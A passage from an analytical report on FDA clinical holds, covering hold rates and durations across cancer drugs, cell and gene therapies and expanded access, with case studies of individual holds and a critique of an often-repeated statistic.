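No full-year count of holds after 2022 appears to be public. CBER had imposed 65 holds in 2023 when Pink Sheet got its figures partway through the year. The best substitute is FDA's count of sponsors' responses to holds, which fell 31 percent, from 344 in fiscal 2022 to 239 in fiscal 2025. This suggests that holds have become less frequent since their peak.

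The number of responses is an imperfect substitute for the number of holds. A response may arrive a year after the hold, and some holds get several responses while others get none. The response count also leaves out biosimilars. In fiscal 2022, FDA received only about seven responses for every ten holds, even using the lower total of 495 holds. Unless the response count misses many INDs, a large share of sponsors either took a very long time to respond or never did. A fall in responses could therefore mean that more sponsors are giving up, rather than that FDA is imposing fewer holds.

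FDA has meanwhile lost many of the people who review INDs and sponsors' responses. In April 2025 the government announced layoffs that included around 3,500 FDA employees, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Between 30 June and 30 September 2025, CDER lost 746 people and hired 6, while CBER lost 325 and hired 101 (BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA*). Staffing fell by 13 percent at CDER and 14 percent at CBER over that period. The agency was rebuilding by November 2026 but still had more than 1,000 open jobs. A lawyer quoted in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) expects no quick end to the shortage.

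Fewer staff could raise or lower the number of holds. Reviewers with less time may impose a hold over a problem they would once have settled by telephone, which would fit Marks's remark about workload. But an overstretched agency might let more new trials start by default after thirty days. Holds would probably last longer, because a trial on hold cannot proceed until FDA lifts the hold.

There is little sign of this effect so far. FDA answered 96 percent of responses within thirty days in fiscal 2019 (189 of 197), 91 percent in fiscal 2024 and 89 percent in the preliminary figures for fiscal 2025. Most of that decline came before the cuts. Fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September, just as the wave of departures that BioCentury counted was ending, so its figures can show only the beginning of any slowdown. FDA's next performance report will cover fiscal 2026, the first full year with the smaller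 staff. It will show whether FDA is replying later, but not how many holds it imposed.

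## Cancer drugs, gene therapies and requests for single patients

Hold rates differ far more between kinds of product than they have changed over time. Holds per application rose by about 16 percent from 2014 to 2021. In roughly the same years, FDA put on hold about 8 percent of new commercial applications for cancer drugs and about 22 percent of new applications for cell and gene therapies. The rate for non-emergency requests to treat patients outside a trial is about 0.5 percent.

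The evidence on how long holds last is weaker than the evidence on how often they happen. The best rates come from FDA's own counts, but the studies that measure duration by type of product rely on holds that companies announced.

### Cancer drugs at the first review

*An FDA analysis of clinical hold deficiencies affecting investigational new drug applications* (Manning, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) examined new commercial INDs from 2014 to 2017 at the CDER office that then handled cancer and blood diseases. Five of the six authors worked in that office. FDA put 75 of 956 products (7.8 percent) on hold, according to *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* Allowing for chance, the rate could be from 6.3 to 9.7 percent, a range that includes the 8.9 percent rate for all initial INDs in fiscal 2013.

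When deciding on a hold, FDA judges whether a trial's risks are unreasonable, and doctors and patients accept more danger when the disease is cancer. Cancer drugs are often toxic, but their trials are not necessarily put on hold more often.

Some sponsors withdraw an application during the thirty days, perhaps because they expect a hold. Manning and colleagues report that holds and withdrawals together made up under 10 percent of applications, so there were at most 20 withdrawals in addition to the 75 holds.

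Two thirds of the holds came before a phase 1 trial began. Since the study covered new applications, the remaining third were probably for drugs whose first US trial was planned for a later phase, not for trials that FDA stopped midway. Before phase 1, FDA usually asked about safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising it and who could join the trial. Clinical reasons for holds were the most common overall, followed by product quality, then animal studies.

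Most of the held applications were for drugs that nobody had yet taken, or came from sponsors with little experience of FDA. Sponsors can ask to meet FDA before they file, and sponsors of held applications had done so about as often as other sponsors. Experienced sponsors seemed to benefit more from these meetings. Held applications also tended to be filed longer after the meeting, when FDA's advice may have been out of date or the sponsor's plans may have changed.

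Sponsors with difficult drugs may be more likely to ask for a meeting, so the finding doesn't show that the meetings are useless. It is still a reason to be cautious about how much the Expedited IND Pilot will reduce holds, though the pilot offers much more than a single meeting.

### How long announced cancer holds last

In *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022) searched press releases and investor call transcripts on Bloomberg, the financial data service, for "clinical hold". They found 39 holds on cancer products at US-based companies from 2016 to 2021.

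| Reason for the hold | Holds | Lifted | Terminated | Still in force | Median time to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity or a patient's death | 29 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 74 days |
| Product quality | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 108 days |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | – |
| **All** | **39** | **27** | **6** | **6** | – |

Most of these 39 holds followed harm to patients, which can only happen once a trial is running. Clinical reasons are also the most common reasons for holds on new cancer applications, but in those cases FDA's questions are usually about the trial plan.

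The median of 74 days for toxicity holds is not comparable to the median of 108 days for product quality holds. FDA lifted all seven product quality holds, so their median covers the whole group, but the toxicity median covers only the 18 of 29 holds that FDA lifted. As with the 111-day median for fiscal 2013, the median for the whole group is probably longer, and it could easily exceed 108 days.

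Outcomes therefore vary more for a sponsor whose drug has harmed someone than for one with a manufacturing problem. FDA may accept a new dose or closer monitoring within a couple of months, or the program may end. All six terminations were in the toxicity group.

Snyder and colleagues also break down the toxicity holds by type of drug. The median hold lasted 65 days for antibodies that carry a drug to the tumor, 69 for antibodies that draw immune cells to it, 71 for cell therapies and 100 for other immunotherapy. Each group had only four to ten holds, and FDA had lifted only some of them, so these differences mean little.

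The paper's figure for approved cancer drugs is more useful. Small biotech companies developed the drugs behind 40 of FDA's cancer approvals in 2020 and 2021, and nine of the 40 had been on full or partial hold at some point, according to company disclosures. That is 22.5 percent, nearly three times the rate that Manning and colleagues found at the first review. The two groups of drugs are different, but a higher rate is to be expected here because a drug can go on hold at any time in the years between its first trial and its approval. The share for all cancer drugs may be higher still, because this count leaves out drugs that were never approved.

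### Cell and gene therapies

CBER reviews both cell and gene therapies. Cell therapies consist of living cells, such as the immune cells that a laboratory alters to attack a cancer in CAR T therapy. Gene therapies carry genetic material into a patient's cells, often inside a modified virus.

FDA put 126 of 585 new INDs for cell and gene therapies (21.5 percent) on hold in the first thirty days. Marden and Cho (2024), in *Cell & Gene Therapies*, take these figures from a May 2023 FDA letter to Congress covering applications from 2021 to 2023. The therapies were about 2.4 times as likely to go on hold as new drugs at CDER in fiscal 2013, when the rate was 8.9 percent. Allowing for chance, the rate for cell and gene therapies is between 18 and 25 percent, so chance cannot explain the difference.

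Part of this difference may come from the sponsors rather than the products. Kweder and Hilscher (2024), in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies*, point out that academic researchers and small companies with little FDA experience are common in this field. Many of the products are also the first of their kind. Manning and colleagues found that inexperienced sponsors and first-in-human trials also accounted for most holds on cancer drugs. Nobody seems to have compared cell and gene therapies with other products from equally experienced sponsors.

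CBER's holds on these therapies fell from 147 in 2018, the most in a decade, to 70 in 2022, according to counts obtained by Pink Sheet. CBER had imposed another 40 by August 2023, a pace of about 60 a year. These counts include holds on both ongoing trials and new applications.

The change in the hold rate can't be calculated from the fall in holds without a matching count of applications. An industry group quoted by Pink Sheet says the number of INDs at the responsible CBER office rose from under 400 in 2014 to 666 in 2020. But FDA's letter counts only 585 new INDs for cell and gene therapies over more than two years, so the 666 must include something else, such as older INDs or other products. Still, holds per application fell unless applications also dropped by half.

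Probably more than half of CBER's holds on cell and gene therapies between January 2021 and August 2023 were on new applications rather than running trials. CBER imposed 126 holds on new applications in that period, and at most 257 holds in total (up to 147 in 2021, a record, 70 in 2022 and 40 in 2023). Adverse events in running trials, which cause most of the announced holds, therefore account for a smaller share of all CBER's holds on these therapies.

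#### Trials of one viral vector

Many gene therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus not known to cause disease, to deliver a gene. *rAAV immunogenicity, toxicity, and durability in 255 clinical trials* (Shen, Liu and Ou, 2022) covers trials of AAV therapies from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, up to June 2022. It adds details from journal articles, conference talks, press releases and financial filings.

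The 255 trials had 30 clinical holds, or about 12 per 100 trials. Eighteen of the holds followed adverse events in the trial itself. The others concerned manufacturing, the device used to deliver the therapy, or toxicity in animals or in related human studies.

This 12 percent and the 21.5 percent for new applications measure different things, so they don't show that AAV therapies are put on hold less often than other gene therapies. The 255 trials go back some 25 years and include trials run abroad, for example by University College London, where FDA may have had no say. A trial that FDA blocked at the outset might never have been registered. The count of holds also depends on disclosure, which was probably much patchier in the early years. Shields and Mittal (2023), in *Growing Pains in Cell and Gene Therapy*, found 65 holds on cell and gene therapies over five years, about 40 percent of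 them on AAV products. That makes about 26 AAV holds in five years, compared with 30 in the whole period that Shen and colleagues searched.

Shen and colleagues found serious adverse events after treatment in 78 of the trials. There were 18 known holds over adverse events, so at most 18 of those 78 trials, fewer than a quarter, had one.

### How long cell and gene therapy holds last

The most cited figure for the length of these holds is an average of 6.2 months, from Wills, Drago and Pietrusko (2023), who studied 33 holds that companies announced between January 2020 and December 2022. Kweder and Hilscher report that FDA had lifted about 80 percent of the 33 by the end of the study. Some lasted more than 19 months. CBER's counts imply at least 210 holds on these therapies in the same three years, so the study covered at most one in six.

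The 6.2 months is a mean, which a few very long holds can pull up. Shields and Mittal, who work at the consultancy Health Advances, report a mean of 158 days and a median of 115 for their 65 holds. If durations were spread in the same way in the sample that Wills and colleagues used, its median would be about four and a half months. The 6.2-month mean for gene therapy holds is two and a half times the 74-day median for cancer drugs, but much of that difference comes from comparing a mean with a median.

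The average hold in a third sample was also 6.2 months. CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reports on a conference poster by Harish Venkatesh and Eunkoo Pacifici of the University of Southern California, who compiled 94 holds on all kinds of product from January 2020 to January 2024. The match may be a coincidence, or the poster may repeat the earlier figure, but either way it adds little. The sample is also incomplete, since FDA imposed about 500 holds in 2022 alone, although the article describes the 94 as "all clinical holds" of the period.

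The samples are more consistent on which holds last longest. Manufacturing holds lasted 8.4 months on average in the study by Wills and colleagues, compared with four to six months for holds over adverse events, protocol changes or animal data. Snyder and colleagues found the same order among the cancer holds that FDA lifted.

The likely explanation is the work needed to answer FDA. In at least half of the lifted holds that Wills and colleagues studied, FDA required a change to the trial protocol, which a sponsor can often write in weeks. But fixing a manufacturing fault may require developing a new test, making new batches and waiting for results. Potency is a common problem. A potency test checks that each batch has its intended effect in the body, which is hard to measure for living cells. In draft guidance of December 2023, which Kweder and Hilscher describe, FDA warns that it may hold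 a study if the sponsor can't assure potency. In phase 2 and 3 the problem can also count as a flaw in the trial's design, because a trial of batches that vary in strength can't show whether the therapy works.

*Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products*, a commentary by Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), lists other faults that stop cell therapies at this stage, including incomplete donor screening, inadequate tests for microbes, and trial plans with no treatment ready for the dangerous immune reactions the cells can cause. For the manufacturing faults, it draws mainly on Chinese guidelines. It also notes that FDA has relaxed some early manufacturing requirements, provided sponsors can show that later versions of a product are comparable to earlier ones. If reviewers apply the relaxed requirements widely, the longest type of hold should become rarer, and figures from 2020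 to 2022 will overstate the delay.

FDA staff could settle many of these questions because they can read every hold letter. In *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (2008), Wonnacott, Lavoie and colleagues reviewed the hold letters from the CBER office that then handled cell and gene therapies. They found that the same deficiencies kept recurring, and thought sponsors who knew about them could avoid many holds. CBER staff examined holds on these therapies again in 2025, in *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, by Tull, Boehmer and colleagues.

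### The claim of 40 percent of holds and 2 percent of trials

FDA's figures for new applications indicate that a trial of a cell or gene therapy is about 2.4 times as likely to go on clinical hold as any other trial. Articles about these therapies often repeat that the therapies account for 40 percent of FDA's clinical holds but only 2 percent of trials. If both percentages were right and covered the same trials, the ratio would be about 33.

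The 40 percent figure appeared in a March 2023 letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) in which Representatives Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo questioned CBER's director about holds. Their footnote cites Endpoints News' *Hold the phone, biopharma* (2022), which reported a note by Jefferies analyst Michael Yee, so the figure probably began as a bank's estimate. In the same sentence, they put CBER's share of all FDA holds at 90 percent. By Pink Sheet's counts, the share in 2022 was 23 percent (115 of 495), so the letter is not a reliable source for either number.

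According to Kweder and Hilscher, Wills and colleagues paired the 40 percent with the 2 percent. Kweder and Hilscher specify that the 2 percent is a share of trials listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, a detail that later versions dropped or garbled. Manufacturing Chemist's *CMC Issues are a Leading Cause of Cell & Gene Therapies Clinical Holds* (2025) refers to "nearly 40% of all clinical holds reported by the NIH", apparently because the National Institutes of Health runs the registry, though it doesn't impose holds. MasterControl's *One Patient. One Batch. No Second Chances*, a software vendor's article from 2026, cites Kweder and Hilscher but mentions only "about 2% of trials".

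The 40 percent covers only FDA's holds, while the 2 percent is a share of a registry that lists trials from all over the world, including many that finished years ago and many that involve no drug. The registry had more than 5,000 gene therapy trials by 2023. If those were 2 percent of the total, the total was about 250,000. CDER, by comparison, had about 10,000 INDs with any activity in fiscal 2013. Most of the registry's trials could not have gone on an FDA hold in the period that the 40 percent describes.

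Marden and Cho use a better denominator, estimating that cell and gene therapies were about 8 percent of drugs in development, which would lower the ratio from 33 to about 8. But they still use 40 percent as these therapies' share of holds, which is also wrong, at least for 2022. The 70 holds on these therapies that year were 14 percent of the 495 in the center counts, or 9 percent of the Wall Street Journal's 747.

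The claim would have been nearly true four years earlier, in 2018, when CDER imposed 234 holds and CBER imposed 147 on cell and gene therapies. CBER's holds on other products peaked at 95 in 2020, so there were at most 95 in 2018. Cell and gene therapies therefore accounted for between 31 and 39 percent of the two centers' holds that year.

Cell and gene therapies also account for about 40 percent of the holds that companies announce. In Venkatesh and Pacifici's poster, they made up 62 percent of the holds on biological products, or 37 to 44 percent of all 94 holds. The share is a range because the poster's figures, as CGTLive reports them, leave ten holds unassigned. Jefferies may also have counted announced holds.

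Cancer trials show a similar pattern, making up 43 percent of the poster's holds but 22 percent of trials. Manning and colleagues, however, found an ordinary hold rate for new cancer drugs. Both findings could be true if FDA halts cancer trials already under way unusually often, or if cancer companies are more likely to announce a hold.

### Treatment outside trials

Expanded access, also called compassionate use, lets a patient take an unapproved drug as treatment outside an ordinary trial. Most requests are for a single patient, and the patient's doctor usually acts as the sponsor. FDA's regulations require that the disease be serious or immediately life-threatening and that no comparable or satisfactory treatment exist. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with trials that could lead to the drug's approval. For a single patient, the doctor must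 also judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease.

In an emergency, FDA can authorize treatment by telephone and receive the paperwork later. Other requests go through the same thirty-day review as any IND, unless FDA gives permission sooner. FDA put **24 of 4,627 non-emergency applications, or 0.52 percent**, on hold (between 0.3 and 0.8 percent, allowing for chance). That is roughly one seventeenth of the rate for initial INDs in fiscal 2013.

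The rate is low partly because FDA weighs a drug's risks against its potential benefit to the person taking it. A patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment may reasonably accept a much larger risk than a healthy volunteer in a phase 1 trial, who gains nothing from the drug and for whom even a modest unexplained risk may be too much.

FDA also tends to know more about the drug in a single-patient request. The manufacturer has usually filed its own IND, and the doctor can rely on that information with the manufacturer's permission. Reviewers have then already seen the manufacturing details and animal studies, and problems with these cause many of the holds on new drugs. The reviewers mostly still need to check the patient's history, the dose and the monitoring plan, where a doctor can correct problems quickly.

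Manufacturers also screen requests. FDA can't make a company supply its drug, so a request the company refuses normally never becomes an application. Companies have reason to refuse the riskiest cases, since a death could damage the drug's prospects. The 0.52 percent is the chance that FDA objects once a doctor and a company have agreed. It doesn't measure how many patients who ask for a drug get it.

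Counting expanded access requests together with ordinary applications would produce a misleading hold rate. Suppose FDA received 1,000 ordinary new INDs and put 89 on hold, and also received 1,000 expanded access requests and put 5 on hold. The combined rate would be 4.7 percent, although the rate was 8.9 percent for ordinary INDs and 0.5 percent for expanded access requests.

Holds on single-patient requests are also too rare to explain the gap between the Wall Street Journal's 747 holds in 2022 and the 495 in the center counts, even if the Journal included them. At a rate of 0.52 percent, it would take about 48,000 non-emergency requests to produce the extra 252 holds, more than ten times the number of requests in this count.

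### Rates and durations by study

| Study | Sample | Hold rate or count | Time to lifting | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning and colleagues | 956 new commercial cancer products, 2014–2017 | 7.8% | – | Leaves out university sponsors and running trials |
| Snyder and colleagues | 39 cancer holds, 2016–2021 | – | Median 74 days (toxicity), 108 days (product quality) | Announced holds at surviving companies; medians cover lifted holds only |
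| FDA's letter, in Marden and Cho | 585 new cell and gene therapy INDs, 2021–2023 | 21.5% | – | Leaves out running trials |
| CBER's counts, in Pink Sheet | All cell and gene therapy holds | 147 in 2018, 70 in 2022 | – | No matching count of applications |
| Wills and colleagues, in Kweder and Hilscher | 33 cell and gene therapy holds, 2020–2022 | – | Mean 6.2 months, some over 19 | Announced holds; mean covers the 80% that FDA lifted |
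| Shields and Mittal | 65 cell and gene therapy holds over five years | – | Mean 158 days, median 115 | Includes only a small share of CBER's holds |
| Venkatesh and Pacifici, in CGTLive | 94 holds on all products, 2020–2024 | – | Mean 6.2 months | Announced holds; the average may not be independent |
| Shen and colleagues | 255 trials of AAV gene therapies, to June 2022 | 12 holds per 100 trials | – | Includes trials abroad; depends on disclosure |
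| Wonnacott and colleagues | Hold letters for cell and gene therapies | – | – | Held applications only, with none that FDA let proceed for comparison |
| Expanded access applications | 4,627 non-emergency applications | 0.52% | – | Companies turn down some requests before FDA sees them |

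## Individual holds from order to lifting

The samples of announced holds give the length of each hold, but not how much of that time FDA and the sponsor each used. Company statements about individual holds help separate the two. Among the seven products below, sponsors used more than four fifths of the time in the two longest holds that FDA has lifted. In the shorter ones, which lasted roughly 75 to 105 days, FDA may have used well over half.

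These cases are hand-picked, and all come from companies that disclosed their holds, so they can't show how long a typical hold lasts. Most involve trials that were already running. The dates are generally when the company made its announcement, which may be a few days after FDA's decision.

The formula for time to lifting includes the wait for FDA's hold letter in the sponsor's first period of work. Here that wait counts as FDA's time, because a sponsor can start on the problem before the letter arrives but can't answer every issue until it does. If FDA meets its thirty-day deadlines for sending the letter and for replying to the sponsor's response, it accounts for at most sixty days of a hold that ends after one round.

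### Magrolimab and lacutamab

On 25 January 2022, Gilead (2022) announced a partial hold on trials that combined its cancer drug magrolimab with azacitidine, a chemotherapy drug. Investigators had reported more unexpected serious reactions in some trial arms than in others, and suspected the treatment had caused them. Gilead had found no clear trend in the reactions. Patients already in the trials could keep taking the drug.

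FDA lifted this hold on 11 April, 76 days after the announcement, once it had reviewed the full safety data from each trial (Global Genes, *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Gilead’s MDS and AML Magrolimab Studies*, 2022). Gilead therefore needed to assemble and explain results from patients it had already treated rather than run a new experiment.

A second partial hold covered magrolimab trials in lymphoma and multiple myeloma. Gilead announced on 3 June in *All Magrolimab Studies Re-Opening for Patient Enrollment in the U.S* (2022) that FDA had lifted it after a similar review. The review found no new safety signal, and Gilead did not have to change its safety language further. The hold began after the January announcement, which described the other magrolimab trials as unaffected, and was in force by 12 April, so it lasted between about 52 and 129 days.

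FDA put magrolimab on hold again in February 2024, and Gilead stopped developing it for blood cancers. A list of lifted holds would include the drug's two holds from 2022 but omit the 2024 hold, which mattered most to its future.

Lacutamab, an antibody for certain lymphomas, went on partial hold after a patient died in a trial. The drug's developer, Innate Pharma (2024), announced the hold on 5 October 2023. The first explanation for the death was hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a severe inflammation throughout the body. Fierce Biotech reported that FDA asked the company for measures to limit the risk of further cases.

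Innate examined the death with independent experts and attributed it to the patient's aggressive cancer rather than the drug. On 4 January 2024, 91 days after announcing the hold, Innate announced that FDA had lifted it. Innate's response to FDA seems to have relied on a close study of this one case, and perhaps on new precautions in the trial, both of which it could do without treating anyone new.

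An earlier partial hold on lacutamab had a different cause. A subcontractor, Rentschler Fill Solutions, had filed for bankruptcy and withdrawn its certificate for the batches it had produced, according to Endpoints News' *FDA lifts partial hold on cancer drug after Innate resolves manufacturing issue*. Innate had already stopped treating new patients after talks with European regulators. The company needed usable drug, so revising the trial plan would not have solved the problem. FDA lifted the hold after a favorable assessment of a new batch, as FDAnews' *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Innate Pharma’s T-Cell Lymphoma Trial* reported.

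### Lovo-cel

On 20 December 2021, bluebird bio (2021) announced a partial hold on treating patients under 18 with lovo-cel, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease. An adolescent still had anemia 18 months after receiving the therapy, and the company was already investigating why. The patient was otherwise well, with no sign of cancer.

The company had to establish whether its therapy had caused the anemia. BioPharma Dive reported that data later linked this case, and another in an adult, to alpha thalassemia trait, an inherited condition. According to Maia's *Lovo-cel Testing on Children, Teens With SCD Resumes After Stoppage*, the adolescent carried two deletions in a gene involved in the condition. On 19 December 2022, 364 days after disclosing the hold, bluebird bio announced that FDA had lifted it.

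A genetic test takes far less than a year, so much of the hold was probably spent working out which explanation to test, gathering evidence from other patients and persuading FDA that the explanation was sufficient. At the start of such a hold, neither FDA nor the sponsor knows which evidence will resolve it.

For patients under 18, the hold suspended enrollment, cell collection, the treatment that prepares the body for the therapy, and the infusion. Adults could still enroll and receive the therapy. When FDA lifted the hold, bluebird was still on track to apply for approval in early 2023, and FDA approved the therapy that December. The medical news site AJMC (2023) says the hold delayed lovo-cel's progress, but any delay to the approval was probably much shorter than the year of trial access that children lost.

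### GH001

GH001 is an inhaled form of mebufotenin, a psychedelic also known as 5-MeO-DMT, for treatment-resistant depression. FDA put its IND on hold in 2023 for "Insufficient information to assess risks to human subjects" (OINDP News, *FDA lifts clinical hold on IND for GH Research’s GH001 inhaled mebufotenin*, 2026). This is the broadest legal ground for a hold.

FDA asked GH Research for an inhalation toxicology study in a non-rodent species, another in rats, more evidence that the inhaler's design worked as intended, and an updated investigator brochure (GH Research, 2025). The company could have updated the brochure quickly, but a sponsor can send its complete response only after finishing every item.

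GH Research had finished the toxicology studies by January 2025. In an update on 10 January, it argued that the airway changes seen in rats were specific to rats. It was still preparing its answer about the inhaler. It sent FDA the complete response in June and announced the submission on the 20th.

GH Research reported on 23 July that FDA's reply left one issue open. More data was one way to resolve it. On 5 January 2026, the company announced that the hold had ended, describing this as clearance to enroll patients in the United States.

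| Stage of the GH001 hold | Dates | Days | Who had the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold order to completed animal studies | 2023 to 10 January 2025 | 376 to 740 | Sponsor, after a wait for FDA's letter |
| Inhaler evidence and preparation of the response | 10 January to June 2025 | 142 to 161 | Sponsor |
| FDA's first review | June to 23 July 2025 | 33 to 52 | FDA |
| Second response and FDA's second review | 23 July 2025 to 5 January 2026 | 166 | Sponsor, then FDA |
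| **Whole hold** | **2023 to 5 January 2026** | **736 to 1,100** | |

The ranges are wide because this report gives only the year of the order and the month of the first response. FDA could have met the deadline for its first review if GH Research received the reply some days before announcing it, although the review may look late in the table.

The second round dealt with a single issue but took 166 days, more than twice as long as the whole hold on magrolimab with azacitidine. If FDA answered the second response within thirty days, the company spent at least 136 days preparing it. Even a refusal that looks nearly favorable can extend a hold by many months.

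GH001's development continued during the hold, even though the company could not enroll patients under its US application. The company announced results from two phase 2a trials in January 2025 and from a phase 2b trial in February. FDA's order does not apply to trials that a company runs abroad under other countries' rules. Because the company could run its early trials elsewhere, the drug fell behind by less than the two to three years it spent on hold.

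### RGX-314 and the wait for a letter

RGX-314 is a gene therapy from REGENXBIO for two eye diseases, wet age-related macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy. On 18 October 2019, an FDA official told the company by telephone and email that trials for both diseases were on full hold. A week later, a different official wrote that the hold on the macular degeneration trial was partial, BioPharma Dive reported. That trial could not enroll new patients, but enrolled patients still waiting for the therapy could receive it.

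The only reason Regenxbio had received for the hold was "issues associated with [RGX-314's] delivery systems". FDAnews' *Regenxbio Sues FDA Over Clinical Hold on Retinal Disease Treatment* (2019) describes the dispute as covering two INDs.

REGENXBIO sued FDA in a federal court in Washington on 7 November, asking the court to set the holds aside. The company argued that FDA had broken the drug law and its own regulations by giving neither advance notice nor a reasoned basis for the holds, according to *Regenxbio Sues FDA Over Unexplained Clinical Trial Hold* (Brennan, 2019). The company also called the decision "arbitrary and capricious", the standard under which US courts can overturn an agency's action.

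Beyond the eye trials, the lawsuit also challenged the part of the statute that lets FDA order holds for reasons set by regulation, in addition to unreasonable risk to participants (Livornese, 2019, *Gene Therapy Company Sues FDA After Being Placed on Clinical Hold*). If the company had won on this point, FDA could have lost some of its grounds for putting trials on hold.

The company complained too early that FDA had not explained the hold. It sued on day 20, before FDA's 17 November deadline for sending its letter. A short phrase about delivery systems may have been enough for the initial order. The complaint about advance notice was stronger, because FDA must normally try to settle a problem before ordering a hold.

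FDA removed the hold in January 2020, between 75 and 105 days after the first call. The holds on magrolimab with azacitidine and on lacutamab lasted about as long, so little evidence suggests that suing made FDA move faster. The dispute does show why the wait for the letter should count as FDA's time, because a company that knows only that something is wrong with a delivery system may not know whether to run a test, replace a device or rewrite its instructions.

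### RGX-111 and RGX-121

In January 2026, FDA put two more of REGENXBIO's gene therapies on hold, this time because of a brain tumor in one child. RGX-111 treats Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 treats Hunter syndrome, both rare inherited diseases that can damage the brain. REGENXBIO (2026) announced on 28 January that a routine scan had found the tumor in a five-year-old who had no symptoms and had received RGX-111 four years earlier.

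Early genetic tests showed that DNA from the therapy's viral vector had inserted into the tumor cells' genome. The insertion was associated with overactivity of PLAG1, a gene that can contribute to cancer. The company had not established that the therapy caused the tumor. It had found no tumors in the other nine children who received RGX-111 or in the 32 who received RGX-121.

FDA extended the hold to RGX-121 because the products and patients were similar and might share the risk. The company's chief executive objected that these were separate therapies and that the investigation was unfinished. But if the risk came from the type of vector or the way doctors delivered it, waiting for a tumor in the RGX-121 trial would have exposed more children to that risk. The lack of tumors in 32 children is also weak reassurance about a rare harm that may take years to appear. Even if one in twenty children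 developed such a tumor, a group of 32 would have about a one in five chance of having none.

On 14 May, REGENXBIO reported that FDA had lifted the hold on RGX-121, at most 106 days after the company announced the hold. The company called the hold partial, which it had not done in January, so FDA may have narrowed it in the meantime. The company did not mention FDA lifting the hold on RGX-111 in the May report or in its 24 August statement about RGX-121.

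By then RGX-121 was on hold again. After the RGX-111 case, REGENXBIO had begun scanning patients' brains and spines more widely. In August it disclosed that the scans had found a small nodule or cyst in the spines of five children who had received RGX-121 three to six years earlier. None had symptoms, and radiologists thought the growths were probably benign. Doctors don't normally scan the spines of children with Hunter syndrome, so nobody knows how often such growths occur without the therapy.

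REGENXBIO was again waiting for FDA's full letter. It had described a July meeting with the agency as productive, and on 6 August it reported that it was on track to resubmit its application to sell RGX-121, which FDA had declined in February. Eighteen days later, it no longer expected to resubmit soon. CGTLive's *FDA Places New Clinical Hold On RGX-121 for Hunter Syndrome* (2026) counted the hold as the therapy's second regulatory setback of the year, but it was the third, after the January hold and the February refusal.

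The first RGX-121 hold correctly counts as a completed case of about three months, but lifting it settled little. The extra scans that followed the January holds produced the evidence for the next hold.

### Time with the sponsor and with FDA

Only the GH001 hold has a dated complete response. For the others, FDA's deadlines set an upper limit on how much of the hold was FDA's time. The table assumes that FDA met those deadlines and that every hold except the one on GH001 ended after one round. For GH001, the table allows 30 days for FDA's letter, 52 for its first review and 30 for its second.

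| Hold | Length in days | FDA's time, at most | Sponsor's time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magrolimab with azacitidine | 76 | 60 (79%) | 16 (21%) |
| Lacutamab, 2023 | 91 | 60 (66%) | 31 (34%) |
| RGX-314 | 75 to 105 | 60 (57 to 80%) | 15 to 45 (20 to 43%) |
| Lovo-cel | 364 | 60 (16%) | 304 (84%) |
| GH001 | 736 to 1,100 | 112 (10 to 15%) | 624 to 988 (85 to 90%) |

The first RGX-121 hold is missing because the date FDA lifted it is too uncertain. If the hold lasted the full 106 days, FDA used at most 57 percent of that time, but if it ended much sooner, FDA could have used nearly all of the shorter period.

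For the three shorter holds, it is unknown how much of the time FDA used and how much the sponsor used. FDA could have sent its letter and answered the sponsor's response within days of each coming due to it, in which case the sponsor used most of the time. FDA could also have used every day it was allowed, so faster replies might shorten such holds a great deal. Halving both of FDA's deadlines would have saved up to 30 of the 76 days in the first magrolimab hold.

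The same change would have shortened lovo-cel's 364-day hold by at most 30 days, or 8 percent. Even if that hold took two rounds, FDA's letter and replies would account for no more than 90 days, a quarter of the total. Most of the time in a long hold goes to the work between FDA's letters.

The sponsor is responsible for that work but doesn't control how much FDA asks for. FDA asked GH Research for two animal studies, and a narrower request would have meant a shorter hold. The company might have avoided the hold altogether if it had filed those studies at the start. The split shows who was working at each stage, but not whether FDA asked for too much or the company filed too little.

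### The kind of answer and the length of the hold

If the required work drives the length of a hold, holds that a sponsor can answer from existing records should end sooner than those that need new evidence. These cases fit that expectation:

| Hold | What the answer required | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| Magrolimab with azacitidine | Review of safety data from patients already treated | 76 |
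| Magrolimab in lymphoma and myeloma | Review of safety data from patients already treated | 52 to 129 |
| Lacutamab, 2023 | Study of one death, with measures to limit risk | 91 |
| RGX-314 | An answer about the delivery systems, of unclear extent | 75 to 105 |
| RGX-121, first hold | Unclear, though the company expanded its monitoring | At most 106 |
| Lovo-cel | New evidence on the cause of patients' anemia | 364 |
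| GH001 | New animal studies, inhaler evidence and an updated brochure | 736 to 1,100 |

All of these holds involved more than paperwork. The three that sponsors could answer mainly with existing data lasted about four months at most, and the two that needed new evidence lasted a year or more.

The test is weak because only five holds remain once the two unclear cases are left out, and two of those five concern the same drug. The two holds that needed new evidence would be the longest by chance one time in ten. It is also easier to tell old evidence from new after the fact. If bluebird had found the genetic explanation in a month and FDA had accepted it at once, the hold might look like a simple review of one patient's case.

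There is still good reason to believe the pattern, because an animal study takes time however urgent the problem is, while a company can speed up an analysis of existing data by assigning more people to it. The pattern also fits the larger samples of announced holds, in which manufacturing problems took longer to resolve than other problems.

The second RGX-121 hold will probably last much longer than the first. The company believes the spinal growths need longer follow-up, and the investigators plan to monitor them with periodic scans. More staff or faster replies from FDA can't speed up that follow-up.

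## What the hold figures leave out

Published hold figures probably understate how often FDA objects to trials and how long its objections delay them. They also leave out the time sponsors spend on extra work to avoid holds, and any harm that holds prevent. The extra work could take more time than the holds do, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony from FDA officials and drug companies.

### Where the datasets agree and differ

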